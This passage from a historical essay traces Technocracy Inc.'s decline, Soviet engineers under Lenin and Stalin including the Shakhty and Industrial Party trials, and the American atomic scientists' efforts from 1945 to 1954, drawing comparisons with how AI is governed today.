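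But fifteen people went home without shoes, and they left no certificates behind. Some of them may have had holes in their shoes, while some earlier buyers may have been getting a spare pair. With ordinary prices, the price of shoes would rise until only 25 people still wanted to buy them. The technocrats could not allow this, because a price that rises when shoes run short no longer measures energy.

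A well-known fault of ordinary prices is that they give a rich person's whim more weight than a poor person's need. The Technate's equal incomes would have removed most of that fault, so flexible prices might have worked unusually well there, but its designers ruled them out on principle.

Things other than energy can also be scarce. Fezer left human effort out of the calculation because it made up less than 2 per cent of the energy used. A violin that takes a craftsman two months to make would then cost little more than the wood, the glue and the heating of the workshop. Everyone could afford one, but there would be far too few. American Heritage makes a similar objection about services, and adds that energy units are just another price system.

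The technocrats answered that abundance would spare people from choosing between goods such as shoes and lamps, because there would be more of everything than they could use. Fezer candidly accepted that certificates would not work in a society "operating under scarcity conditions", which is a major concession. The scheme offered a way to distribute abundant goods once they existed, but it gave planners no method for reaching abundance, and the choices along the way are the hard part of running an economy.

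### Uniforms, a ban and a motorcade

Technocrats who disliked Scott's leadership joined a rival body, the Continental Committee on Technocracy, which leaned towards gradual reform. Technocracy Inc. outlasted it and became very different from what its founders had started at Columbia. Members wore grey suits, drove grey cars, saluted, and belonged to numbered divisions based on latitude and longitude. Vancouver had a technocratic orchestra, and twelve men in grey formed the guard of honour at a Winnipeg wedding in 1940.

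Nobody knows how many members the movement had. American Heritage dates its peak to early 1933 and says technocracy clubs may have had as many as a quarter of a million members, but these were loose local groups with no shared membership list. Adair puts the organisation's greatest strength in 1938–40, long after the newspapers had lost interest, and The Brooklyn Rail says it had hundreds of thousands of members in those years. Scott claimed half a million in California alone in 1934, but no evidence supports this figure, which would have been about one Californian in twelve, counting children. Reporters saw much smaller crowds, such as the roughly 1,500 people who heard Scott in Winnipeg in October 1939.

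In June 1940, as France was falling, the Canadian cabinet banned Technocracy along with the Communist Party, the Jehovah's Witnesses and about ten other organisations. The prime minister, Mackenzie King, told the House of Commons that one of Technocracy's aims was to overthrow the government by force. Police padlocked its offices and took the records and furniture. Scott thought the real cause of the ban was his plan for "total conscription", under which the state would conscript wealth and industry as well as soldiers. His delegates had presented it to a conference of western municipalities that month.

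The evidence for King's charge seems to have been poor. Argyle found that nobody had shown that the technocrats advocated violence. A court fined one Saskatchewan man 25 dollars for paying for a newspaper advertisement against the ban, but an appeal court overturned the fine. Joshua Haldeman, a Regina chiropractor and Elon Musk's grandfather, was tried for belonging to an illegal organisation and acquitted. He later moved to South Africa. The government lifted the ban on 15 October 1943 without explanation, and it was still withholding some of the files when Argyle first published the article in 2007.

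The movement in Canada survived the ban. On 1 July 1947, after a drive that began in Los Angeles, 600 cars crossed into British Columbia for what Scott called Operation Columbia. Five thousand people paid a dollar each to hear him in Vancouver, where a local reporter thought he sounded bored and sleepy. But the post-war slump that technocrats expected never came, and the motorcade was their last big public event. The movement also faded in the United States, where it had not been banned. Scott led what remained until he died in 1970.

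### Why technocracy failed

The New Deal, President Roosevelt's programme of public works, relief and regulation, came too late to explain the end of the technocracy craze. The New York Times ran the headline "Technocracy Cult Now Is On The Wane" on 29 January 1933, and Roosevelt took office on 4 March. If Adair is right about membership, Technocracy Inc. also did most of its growing while the New Deal was in force. The New Deal is still the usual explanation, and Argyle, for one, writes that interest in technocracy died down once the programme began putting people back to work. It better explains why the movement never got a second chance, because reformers who wanted experts to have more say over the economy could now work for the government.

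Scott lost Columbia's support because his credentials were false. The university had made the charts respectable, but its professors had reputations to lose and could not stay associated with a man whose degree nobody could trace. His followers were not much bothered. Thousands joined Technocracy Inc. after newspapers had been covering his past for months.

*Technocracy and the American dream* (Akin, 1977) attributes the rapid decline to a failure of political thought, because the technocrats never worked out how to reconcile an aristocracy of technicians with democracy. This seems right. The technocrats could not explain why voters should accept rule by people they had not chosen, and they had no way of getting into office even if voters accepted it. Scott believed collapse was inevitable, so he saw little need for a plan. The journalist George Soule pointed out at the time that this belief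 was convenient, since nobody has to work for a change that is bound to happen.

The Social Credit movement in the Canadian province of Alberta had economic ideas that Adair considers no more rational than Scott's, yet it won the provincial election of 1935 and formed a government. Evidently a party with odd economic ideas could still win power in the Depression if it was willing to ask for votes. However, Social Credit did not ask voters to give up voting, which must have made its case easier to make.

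Engineers' refusal to join Technocracy matters most for Veblen's argument, because the only weapon he could find for them was a strike, which needed several thousand technicians in the right jobs. In January 1933 a news agency reported that Technocracy had secretly enlisted about 2,000 engineers and scientists. Even if that was true, it was less than 1 per cent of the 300,000 engineers and technical experts then in the country, and there is no sign that any of them were ready to strike. Most established engineers and their societies wanted nothing to do with Scott's movement, which the historian Edwin Layton called a "grotesque parody" of American engineers' attempts in those decades to win some independence from business.

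Veblen had predicted this in 1921 and correctly explained why. Engineers saw themselves as employees and expected to rise by serving their companies. Mass unemployment might have weakened that loyalty, and it did bring Scott his draftsmen, but people without jobs could not shut down a power station by walking out. The public also had a new reason for doubt, because the most famous engineer in America was Herbert Hoover, the president who had failed to end the Depression. Al Smith, a former governor of New York, said the country had just tried government by engineers and "the people did not seem to like it", as quoted in the World Socialist Movement's *Technocracy*.

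Technocracy Inc. had a theory of why engineers were indispensable, but very few of its members were engineers. It never held power, so no court or rival had to take power away from it. The Canadian government used its harshest measure against a group that had less control over industry than a single railway union.

M. King Hubbert, a geophysicist who had worked with Scott on the Energy Survey and helped to set up Technocracy Inc., had more influence later through his work on oil. He went to work for Shell, and in 1956 he argued that oil production in any region rises, peaks and declines along a bell-shaped curve. The idea owed something to the technocrats' habit of counting energy instead of dollars, and oil companies and governments argued about it for decades.

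## Soviet engineers and the Industrial Party trial, 1917–1931

Russian engineers had already tried striking, which Veblen thought was American technicians' only weapon. After the Bolsheviks, Lenin's communist party, seized power in October 1917, technical specialists and civil servants stopped work in protest. The historian Kendall Bailes, quoted in Saint-Andre's *Revolt of the Engineers, Part IV* (2004), writes that these strikes largely ended during 1918.

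The Bolsheviks needed the strikers back. Russia had about 15,000 engineers at the time of the revolution, compared with about 40,000 in Britain, a far smaller country, according to *From Inzhener to ITR*, a thesis on the Soviet engineering profession (Vidumsky, 2011). Few Bolsheviks had any technical training. The Bolsheviks first tried to turn industry over to trade unions and workers' committees, but this failed. According to American Heritage, the country came through its civil war only after the authorities began giving managers and engineers their old jobs back.

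### Lenin's specialists

The Bolsheviks called engineers who had worked under capitalism "bourgeois specialists" and paid them very well. In 1925 a highly qualified specialist in the metal industry earned five or six times as much as a skilled worker, according to *Staged by Dictatorship* (Krasilnikov, 2018), an archival study. Lenin sometimes intervened when the secret police arrested specialists. He thought a major specialist was worth sparing "even if he is reactionary to the n-th degree".

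Engineers also had their own association, which the party did not control. From 1923 the party put loyal communists in charge of factories, but most of these "red directors" knew little about the machinery, and the engineers under them kept making the technical decisions.

A few specialists influenced national policy. In 1920 a commission of electrical engineers planned 27 large regional power stations, linked by high-voltage lines. Many Bolsheviks thought this reckless when so much of what the country already had was out of order, but Lenin sided with the engineers. Kojevnikov (2013), in *Science as Co-Producer of Soviet Polity*, points out that everyone on the commission was a bourgeois specialist except its chairman, an old acquaintance of Lenin's from the revolutionary underground. The commission, whose engineers were mostly not communists, then became Gosplan, the state planning committee.

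Much of the engineers' bargaining power depended on Lenin, who died in 1924. Alexei Rykov, who succeeded him as head of the government, also defended the specialists, but he was less able to protect them because Stalin was taking control of the party.

### What Palchinsky asked for

In 1901 the tsar's government sent the mining engineer Peter Palchinsky (1875–1929) to Ukraine to find out why coal production was falling. He sent back tables and drawings of the miners' housing, which had earthen floors and four families to a house. When he tried to publish them, the government exiled him to Siberia, according to a Christian Science Monitor review (1993) of historian Loren Graham's book about him, *The Ghost of the Executed Engineer*. Palchinsky believed in planned industrial development, though he was not a socialist, and after the revolution he worked for the Bolsheviks and helped found the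 engineers' association.

Palchinsky wanted engineers to have a say in planning. Until then, higher authorities had decided what they wanted and asked engineers to solve the technical problems. Palchinsky thought engineers should also suggest where development should happen and what form it should take, according to a passage by Graham reproduced in Saint-Andre's *Revolt of the Engineers, Part III*.

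He also wanted planners to pay attention to workers and local conditions. He argued that housing was part of the engineering problem, because an enterprise could not reach full output unless its workers were healthy and decently housed. He warned the government against building giant hydroelectric dams before surveying the rivers in detail and calculating the cost of transmitting the power. He criticised the high accident rates and shoddy housing that came with rapid industrialisation.

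Bailes counts this kind of thinking as technocratic, in the broad sense that technical people wanted more responsibility for society, especially for government policy. In 1922 the engineers' association called the engineer "a citizen of the highest qualifications" and promised to develop Russia's productive forces whatever the political situation. The party claimed to direct everything, so it had some reason to resent this. But the engineers were asking for a say in planning, which was far less than Technocracy Inc.'s demand that politicians hand over control of North America.

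Graham thinks Palchinsky badly misunderstood where Soviet politics was heading, because his programme needed independent professions and a government willing to listen to outsiders. Stalin's government offered neither, but Graham's judgement may be a little harsh. The Bolsheviks had listened to outsiders a great deal in the early 1920s, and an engineer who had seen the electrification plan adopted could reasonably have hoped they would keep listening.

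### The Shakhty trial, 1928

In 1927 officers of the OGPU, the secret police, began to look for signs of sabotage in miners' complaints about low rates and late pay around Shakhty, a coal town in southern Russia. They arrested nine people in the summer and autumn but learned almost nothing from them.

Krasilnikov traces the breakthrough to two men who were both close to collapse by early 1928. A mine manager named Gavrishenko gave testimony, then jumped to his death from a window of the OGPU building in Rostov. A technician named Bashkin, who had been under a psychiatrist's care for years, was interrogated 48 times in about two months. His brother in Germany sometimes sent him parcels of clothes, which the investigators presented as the plotters' link with foreign powers. Even the head of the OGPU doubted the evidence at first, but the regional police chief had convinced Stalin.

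The OGPU then arrested 160 of the nearly 200 pre-revolutionary engineers at the trust that ran the mines. From 18 May to 6 July 1928, the state tried 53 people in a grand Moscow hall, with film cameras running. The charges included driving up costs, neglecting workers and misusing foreign equipment, all supposedly to prepare for a foreign invasion. Twenty defendants pleaded guilty, ten admitted part of the charges and 23 denied everything. Krasilnikov went through nearly 150 investigation files and found no physical evidence of foreign links or an organisation.

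One senior defendant, Matov, told his lawyer he expected to spend a few months in prison and then go back "to production". He later admitted that his confession was false. He had come to believe that people who knew better than he did needed the confession, and that helping them would keep him safe. The lawyer asked his colleagues and learned that almost all the defendants who had confessed were in the same position, so he withdrew from the case.

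The court sentenced eleven men, including Matov, to death. The government commuted six of the sentences, including Matov's, to ten years in prison and announced that it had shot the other five men. Newspapers abroad repeated this, including the Auckland *Sun* in *Five Men Executed* (1928). Some later accounts put the number executed at six, perhaps through confusion with the six commutations. The true number may be three, because Krasilnikov found two of the five on a list from the autumn of 1931, when the council that ran Soviet industry was asking for the release of 21 convicted specialists. The council wanted one of the two men for a potash works in the Urals and the other for a coal trust in Central Asia.

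Historians disagree about why Stalin wanted the trial. Bailes emphasises Stalin's struggle with moderates such as Rykov and Nikolai Bukharin, who opposed much of his economic programme and whom he could discredit by linking them to saboteurs. Sheila Fitzpatrick and Hiroaki Kuromiya put more weight on class war as a way to mobilise workers. Krasilnikov argues that the party was losing the workers' support, as the growing number of strikes showed, and needed to direct their anger at someone else.

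These motives are compatible. Krasilnikov cites a political police report from the Luhansk district that most miners thought the sentences too mild and wanted two-thirds of the defendants shot. Any strike by the engineers would have needed the miners' support.

### The Industrial Party, 1930

Over the next two years, the OGPU made arrests in every branch of industry. It had arrested Palchinsky in April 1928, and it shot him in 1929 without a public trial. He had probably refused to confess, which would have made him useless in a courtroom.

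Eight other engineers went on trial in Moscow from 25 November to 7 December 1930. Prosecutors accused them of leading a secret "Industrial Party" of about 2,000 members that planned to wreck the economy, help foreign armies invade and put engineers in power. They named Palchinsky, who was already dead, as an early leader. The main defendant, a boiler expert named Leonid Ramzin, spoke for three hours on the first day and denounced the others. He had allegedly plotted in 1928 with an émigré industrialist who had died in 1924.

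Stalin's letters, unavailable to historians until long after his death, show him directing the case. In late August 1930 he wrote that Ramzin "must definitely be arrested", and he had already decided how to publicise the testimony. When the OGPU sent him Ramzin's statement in October, he replied that the most interesting part was the timing of the foreign invasion it described, and told them whom to question about it next.

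The indictment contained some truth, because several of the accused had criticised government policy. Ramzin, for instance, had argued that small coal-fired power stations would industrialise the Dnieper region more cheaply than the giant dam the government was building. The prosecution used such advice as evidence of treason.

Solomon writes in *Shakhty Trial* that by 1931 "any nascent threat of technocracy" had been defeated. "Threat" seems too strong, because there is good evidence that engineers wanted more influence but none that they had organised to take power. Bailes argues more carefully that the terror was partly meant to discourage technocratic ideas. Vidumsky objects that Bailes never shows that Stalin saw technocracy as a serious danger. But even if Stalin didn't think engineers could replace him, he could still have wanted to stop them from questioning his plans, and after the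 trial they largely stopped doing so.

The court sentenced five of the eight defendants to death, but the government commuted the sentences to prison terms. It let Ramzin continue his research in prison and later released him. In 1943 he won a Stalin Prize for one of his inventions.

### Why being needed did not protect them

Nobody knows how many engineers the OGPU arrested between 1928 and 1932. Bailes gives a range of 2,000 to 7,000. The lower figure comes from Soviet sources and is also the supposed membership of the Industrial Party. The higher figure comes from a newspaper of the Mensheviks, a rival socialist party, which had informants inside the country.

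The lower figure looks too small. In the Moscow region alone, prosecutors charged 2,520 specialists in 1931, though this number probably includes technicians as well as engineers. If the Menshevik figure is right, the police arrested about 70 per cent of the older university-trained engineers in heavy industry.

They did this during a severe shortage of engineers. The first five-year plan, which began in 1928, called for new steelworks, dams and mines across a country that had only about 18,000 engineers. Such a shortage would normally have given the engineers a very strong bargaining position.

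The Soviet state couldn't do without engineers as a group, but it could arrest them one at a time. Suppose a factory has ten engineers and needs at least seven to run. All ten could close it by stopping work together, but if the police arrest one, the other nine can keep it running, and each now has a good reason to work hard and say nothing. In June 1928 OGPU officers suspected twenty of the forty engineers in Smolensk, but a report that Vidumsky quotes called for gradual arrests, because taking the specialists "in bunches" would leave industry without enough of them. Engineers could protect an arrested colleague only by stopping work on his behalf. By 1930 the OGPU had a unit in every factory, and anyone who organised a stoppage would have confirmed the charge of sabotage.

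The police could also imprison engineers and still use their skills. The chief engineer of the White Sea Canal, which the OGPU built with forced labour, was himself a convicted "wrecker". At Magnitogorsk, the new steel city in the Urals, an American welder named John Scott worked with twenty to thirty prisoner specialists. Some had good apartments and high salaries, and one kept a horse and cart. They lived better than the free workers around them, but they couldn't leave, and the authorities could take away everything they had. Being indispensable kept these men fed and probably saved some of their lives, but they could no longer refuse to work.

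The party was also training replacements. In July 1928 it ordered a thousand of its members into engineering schools and required that workers or their children make up 65 per cent of the students. About 60,000 new engineers graduated during the first plan, and the number working in industry rose from 18,000 to 74,000. Many were poorly trained. Schools taught such narrow specialities that designing locomotives and designing railway carriages were separate degrees. The American engineer Zara Witkin attended a technical council in 1932 and was horrified to find that nobody there could do a cost analysis.

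Most of these graduates were still students when the arrests began, so for several years the party was short of both old and new engineers, and it accepted the loss of output. Within three months of the start of the Shakhty campaign, 80 per cent of the managers and technical staff in that district's mines had been replaced. Coal production in the region fell, although the plan had called for an increase, and in late 1928 the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, met to discuss why. The head of the coal trust and other speakers blamed the Shakhty affair. Krasilnikov reports that Stalin agreed that specialists were necessary and that communists could not run the coalfield alone. Stalin regretted that the affair had made workers trust the authorities less, but judged it positive on balance.

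By the summer of 1930 the economy was close to collapse, partly because of the arrests, but also because of the violent seizure of peasant land, inflation and constantly changing plans. In June 1931 Stalin announced that many of the old specialists had come over to the Soviet side. Prosecutors opened 1,620 wrecking cases in the Moscow region in the first nine months of that year and 56 in the last three. The government released many engineers and gave the profession better pay, housing and food.

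Because engineers were scarce, the state could not do without them as a group and eventually had to treat them better. This came too late for Palchinsky, and the engineers gained comfort but not the say in planning that he had wanted. A factory's chief engineer now needed a ministry's permission for all but the smallest changes. Officials in the Donbas, the main coal region, complained in 1931 that specialists avoided every kind of risk and waited for orders.

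Three years later, Stalin discussed the role of technical people with the English novelist H. G. Wells. According to the transcript, *Marxism Versus Liberalism* (1934), Wells thought that a planned economy would depend on skilled technical people, who could be converted to socialism step by step. Stalin answered that the working class would abolish capitalism and that technical people "do not play an independent role". In Marxist theory, only classes can play an independent role, and engineers were not a class. An engineer, Stalin said, "does not work as he would like to, but as he is ordered".

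Stalin was talking about engineers who served private employers, but Vidumsky reads the remark as Stalin's view of engineers in general, and conditions in Soviet factories support that reading. The remark described Soviet engineers much better in 1934, after Stalin had done a lot to make it true, than in 1920, when a group of them had persuaded Lenin to overrule much of his own party.

### Engineers in the Politburo

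In the late 1930s Stalin's purges killed or imprisoned a large part of the party's leadership, and young communists with engineering degrees from the new schools took over many of the vacant posts. Viacheslav Malyshev left a factory job for an engineering college at 27 and was a minister at 37. By the 1950s most new Politburo members came from this generation, and they remained a majority there until the last years of the Soviet Union. According to the publisher's description of Bailes's *Technology and Society under Lenin and Stalin* (1978), more than three-quarters of recent Politburo members had come from the technical intelligentsia, including Leonid Brezhnev, then the country's leader.

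Kojevnikov argues that the Soviet Union was not a technocracy in the full sense, but came closer to it than any other known society. These men's training influenced what they did in office, and they liked to solve problems with dams, canals and railways. In 1954 a commission of nuclear scientists under Malyshev estimated that about a hundred large hydrogen bombs could make human life on Earth impossible. Kojevnikov credits their arguments with persuading Nikita Khrushchev, the party leader, to announce in 1956 that war with the capitalist countries was avoidable.

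That is an important case of experts changing policy, but Khrushchev made the decision on their advice. Many of the engineers in the leadership had also gone into management straight from college and had hardly practised engineering. They rose because the party trusted them, and it had chosen them largely for their working-class origins and loyalty. An engineer outside the party could run the technical side of a factory but had little hope of rising much further. Ordinary engineers gained little from having so many engineering graduates in the leadership. By the 1970s a construction engineer earned less than the labourers he supervised, which suggests that engineers had not been ruling in their own interest.

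All this suggests that party men with engineering degrees ruled the country. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, had a far better claim to expertise than most of them. In 1968 he wrote an essay on how to avoid nuclear war. He believed his knowledge of the weapons entitled him to speak about policy, but the Politburo, which included many engineering graduates, treated him as a dissident.

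## The American atomic scientists, 1945–1954

Sakharov's American counterparts began arguing with their government in 1945, before the United States bombed Hiroshima. They worked on the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, and some thought that understanding the weapon gave them a duty to help decide how the world should control it. Many AI researchers now say much the same about their own technology, which makes this the closest historical case to AI in that respect.

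The two cases differ in who owns the technology. The US Army controlled the laboratories, the uranium and the bombs. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of early attempts to govern nuclear weapons, points out that private companies, by contrast, develop most AI. President Truman could direct the nuclear work in 1945 by giving an order, but a government that wants to direct AI companies' work, as the US government sometimes has in 2026, must ask, pay or legislate.

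### Warnings before Hiroshima

In June 1945, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory wrote a report for the committee advising the Secretary of War on atomic policy. Their chairman was James Franck, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist who had left Nazi Germany. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) wrote that they did "not presume to speak authoritatively" on national policy. They spoke up because they were a small group of citizens aware of a grave danger unknown to the rest of mankind.

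The scientists argued that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself. Physicists elsewhere knew the basic science, and a country as large as the Soviet Union would almost certainly find uranium. Other nations might need three or four years to make up the American head start and eight to ten to draw level. They also argued that a bigger stockpile would not make Americans safe, because a rival who feared being outgunned might strike first, and American industry was crowded into a few cities.

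That left an international agreement, which would depend on trust. Other countries would hardly trust a nation that had built such a weapon in secret and dropped it on a city without warning. The scientists therefore wanted to demonstrate the bomb to United Nations representatives first, in a desert or on a barren island. For readers who thought an agreement was hopeless, they argued that an arms race would begin as soon as the world learned that the bomb worked, so the United States should delay that moment for as long as possible.

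A surprise attack was a mistake on either assumption, but a pessimist ought to avoid the demonstration as well. The report also had little to offer an official who thought the bomb might end the war within weeks, beyond expressing doubt that it would. Its forecast held up better, as the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

The government had also consulted four more senior physicists, including Enrico Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory at Los Alamos that designed the bomb. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), they wanted to tell the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it, but saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They added that, as scientists, they had "no claim to special competence" in political or military problems.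 The advisory committee sided with them on 21 June, according to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's information office. Officials who wanted to use the bomb could now say that the most eminent scientists agreed with them.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist who had helped start the American bomb effort and signed the Franck Report, tried to reach the president directly. In the spring of 1945, James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, refused to pass on a memorandum from him, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. In July, Szilard asked Truman in *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945) not to use atomic bombs unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. Szilard and 69 others at the Chicago laboratory signed it. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, insisted that the petition go through official channels,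 and according to the museum, neither Truman nor the Secretary of War saw it before the first bomb fell.

Mitchell's *The First Nuclear Protest* reprints a letter that Szilard circulated with the petition. Since the public knew nothing of the choice, Szilard wrote, those who had worked on atomic power "alone are in a position to form an opinion". This is about as close as the scientists came to a technocratic claim, and it rested more on their access to secret information than on their knowledge of physics. Anyone could have weighed a warning to Japan against a surprise attack, but the army had forbidden the scientists to tell anyone that there was a choice.

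The petitioners did not threaten to stop work. A stoppage would have achieved little, because Chicago had finished most of its share of the project and the remaining work was at Los Alamos, where Oppenheimer opposed the petition. Gene Dannen, who transcribed Szilard's text from the archives, found lists there that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often gave the date they had left the project. Dannen concludes that officials used the lists to retaliate, which is plausible, but the lists record no punishment.

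### The fight over the May–Johnson bill

After Hiroshima the scientists were famous and could talk about the bomb in public. On 3 October 1945, Truman asked Congress to pass a bill sponsored by Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson, which the War Department had helped write. The bill would have created a commission with sweeping powers over atomic research, allowed military officers to hold its top posts in some circumstances, and punished leaks with heavy fines and prison. May held a single day of hearings, at which Groves spoke in favor of the bill. Oppenheimer also saw no pressing problem with the bill.

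Szilard and others went to Washington to stop the bill. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes how they lobbied members of Congress and set up a federation with a small office and one secretary. They won the support of the League of Women Voters, the General Federation of Women's Clubs and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a large group of trade unions. Some scientists talked of breaking the army's security rules to force a showdown, according to Time's *The Guilty Men*. May granted a second day of hearings, and Truman withdrew his support for the bill. In December, Senator Brien McMahon introduced a new bill that put civilians in charge. By 1948 the scientists' federation had nearly 2,500 members, according to FAS's *Our History*.

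Veblen had thought that engineers would need allies among workers and the public, and the atomic scientists found such allies within weeks. They were easier to support than Technocracy Inc. because they did not ask for power for themselves. They wanted civilians to run atomic energy, and most of those civilians would not be scientists. Of the first five members of the new Atomic Energy Commission, only Robert Bacher was a physicist. The chairman, David Lilienthal, was a lawyer who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company.

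Public support weakened in February 1946, when Americans learned of a Soviet spy ring and opinion moved towards military control. Truman moved with it, as Zaidi and Dafoe describe. Congress kept the civilian commission but added a committee of officers to advise it on military matters. Late changes to the bill also introduced harsh penalties for spreading nuclear secrets, which the scientists had not wanted, according to President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Truman signed the bill on 1 August.

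### Ownership, secrets and clearances

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the Atomic Energy Commission the only legal owner of any plant that could produce enough material for a bomb. It also owned all fissionable material in the country, meaning the plutonium and enriched uranium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Nobody could patent an invention useful only for atomic weapons. A bomb designer who disagreed with the commission could resign, but could not take the work to a competitor or start a company.

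The Act also created a class of secrets called "restricted data", which covered all information about making atomic weapons or fissionable material unless the commission released it. The definition applied regardless of the information's source, so a physicist's own new idea could be secret as soon as he had it. Anyone who passed on such data in order to injure the United States could face the death penalty. The commission had to get an FBI report on a person's "character, associations, and loyalty" before giving them access.

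Scientists had a weak role in this system. A General Advisory Committee of nine civilians would advise the commission on "scientific and technical matters", but it could not appeal decisions to the president, as the officers' committee could through the Secretary of War or of the Navy. The scientists had won the argument over civilian control, but the bill probably gave the government more control over scientists than any earlier American law in peacetime.

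Secrecy also helped officials win arguments. Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need about twenty years to build a bomb. He was confident partly because of a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, and his critics could not test this evidence because he withheld it. Zaidi and Dafoe trace Truman's belief in a long American monopoly to Groves. Franck's group had given a far more accurate estimate and had warned that cornering the uranium supply would not work.

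The version of the Franck Report released in 1946, during the debate on McMahon's bill, was censored. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, found that the army had removed purely political passages as well as technical ones. One sentence, which someone had typed over and then inked out, seems to say that other countries might come to see the United States as "a nascent Germany".

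### A world authority for dangerous work

The scientists had more ambitious hopes for international control. In January 1946, Byrnes set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which asked a group of consultants to draft a plan. Lilienthal chaired the group and Oppenheimer supplied much of the thinking. They published *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* in March. It proposed a United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority, that would work as follows:

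1. The Authority would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, the raw materials for a bomb.
2. It would run every activity that could lead directly to a weapon, from mining to the plants that made fissionable material.
3. Countries and companies would keep the rest, such as most research and the safer kinds of power reactor, under licence.
4. It would spread its plants among several nations.
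5. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages.

The consultants chose ownership because they did not think inspection would be enough. If countries ran their own uranium mines, inspectors would have to work out what each mine was for. Under the plan, a country would break the rules just by opening a mine.

Spreading the plants was a precaution against seizure. If the American government took over the Authority's plants on American soil, everyone would notice, the Soviet government could take over those on its own soil, and neither would have enough bombs to affect a war for a year or more. The consultants made one technical mistake in believing that the Authority could "denature" fissionable material so that nobody could use it in weapons.

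Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch changed it substantially. He wanted swift punishment for violators and no Security Council veto on atomic matters. He left most mining to private industry, and his version began with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States gave up anything important. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban atomic weapons, destroy them within three months and keep the veto. Since only the United States had atomic weapons, each side was asking the other to make the first major concession.

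In December 1946, ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the Baruch Plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. Baruch's changes cannot have helped, but Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks would have failed anyway, because the American and Soviet governments distrusted each other and by mid-1946 both were negotiating mainly for propaganda. In 1947 Oppenheimer urged Baruch's successor to withdraw from the talks. The United States and the Soviet Union together had fewer than 20 nuclear weapons that year and more than 10,000 by 1959.

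### Would the Authority have been a technocracy?

If the 1946 plan had worked, an agency of unelected specialists would have controlled the most destructive technology in the world. Waqar Zaidi's history of the period places the plan in a tradition he calls technological internationalism. Reviewing the book in *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman (2026) describes this as a loose consensus that the machine age required international government through technical expertise. Its supporters had earlier wanted an international air force. Some drew on experience of policing colonies from the air, and many of the proposed forces would have been the proposer's own air force under another name. The 1946 plan relied heavily on the goodwill of internationally minded scientists on the Authority's staff.

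The consultants had thought about this problem and wanted a UN body to oversee the Authority, much as congressional committees oversee American agencies. They wanted the Authority to have as few activities as security allowed. They also gave it almost no force of its own. Its guards would be "little more than a token", so it could not have held its plants against their host governments.

These checks had gaps. The Authority would have helped draw the line between dangerous and safe work, and its overseers would have needed the Authority's own experts to judge whether the line was right. A small country with no plant on its soil would have gained little from the balance between countries that had one. Baruch's version also removed the veto, the one check a great power could have used alone.

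When the plan failed, this power went to two governments rather than to the public. One was a dictatorship, and in the other, the United States, the president took advice in secret. An agency whose facilities its host countries could seize seems less dangerous than that arrangement, though the agency might not have lasted long.

### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test of 1949 started an argument about whether to build a hydrogen bomb, which would fuse light atoms for energy and could be hundreds of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, met at the end of October, and all eight members present advised against a crash programme. They doubted that the existing design would work. Trying it would also divert reactors from making plutonium, and they thought ordinary atomic bombs were enough to deter a Soviet hydrogen bomb.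 Six of them wrote that the new bomb might become "a weapon of genocide", and the other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "an evil thing considered in any light".

This went beyond the members' legal role of advising on "scientific and technical matters", because whether a weapon is evil is a question about ends. But they could hardly have given honest advice without addressing that question, and they put most of the moral argument in separate annexes so that the commissioners could distinguish it from the engineering.

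Other physicists lobbied hard for the hydrogen bomb, among them Edward Teller, who had been working on the idea since the war, and Ernest Lawrence, one of the four senior advisers of 1945. They found allies in the armed forces and in Congress. McMahon, whose bill the scientists had championed, became one of the bomb's strongest supporters. The commission voted three to two against a crash programme, but Truman overruled it on 31 January 1950, after a meeting with his advisers that lasted about seven minutes.

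The opponents could not repeat their campaign of 1945, because the committee's report was secret and its members could not take their case to the newspapers. The public first heard of the debate when Senator Johnson, a sponsor of the May–Johnson bill, let it slip on television in November 1949. After Truman's decision, the physicist Hans Bethe criticised the hydrogen bomb in Scientific American. The commission objected to some technical details and had 3,000 printed copies burned, and the magazine ran the article with cuts.

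In 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that would work, which removed the committee's main technical objection. Oppenheimer later said the new design was "technically so sweet" that one could not argue with it. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952. American restraint might not have achieved much. Sakharov later wrote that Stalin would have taken it for a trick or a sign of weakness.

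### The case against Oppenheimer

By 1953 Oppenheimer had left the committee but was still a consultant with a security clearance. That November William Borden, until recently the chief aide of the congressional committee on atomic energy, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut Oppenheimer off from secret information. Lewis Strauss, who had voted for the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and now chaired the commission, let him choose between resigning and facing a hearing, and he chose the hearing.

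Nearly all of the roughly two dozen charges against Oppenheimer concerned Communist friends, relatives and donations before and during the war. The most damaging was that in 1943, partly to protect a friend, he had told security officers a false story about an attempt to pass information to the Soviet Union. The last charge was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb and discouraged others from working on it.

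The hearing took place behind closed doors from 12 April to 6 May 1954. The commission's lawyer used secret files that Oppenheimer's lawyers could not see, and the FBI had listened in on Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers. Teller testified that he believed Oppenheimer was loyal, but that he would rather see the country's vital interests "in hands which I understand better, and therefore trust more".

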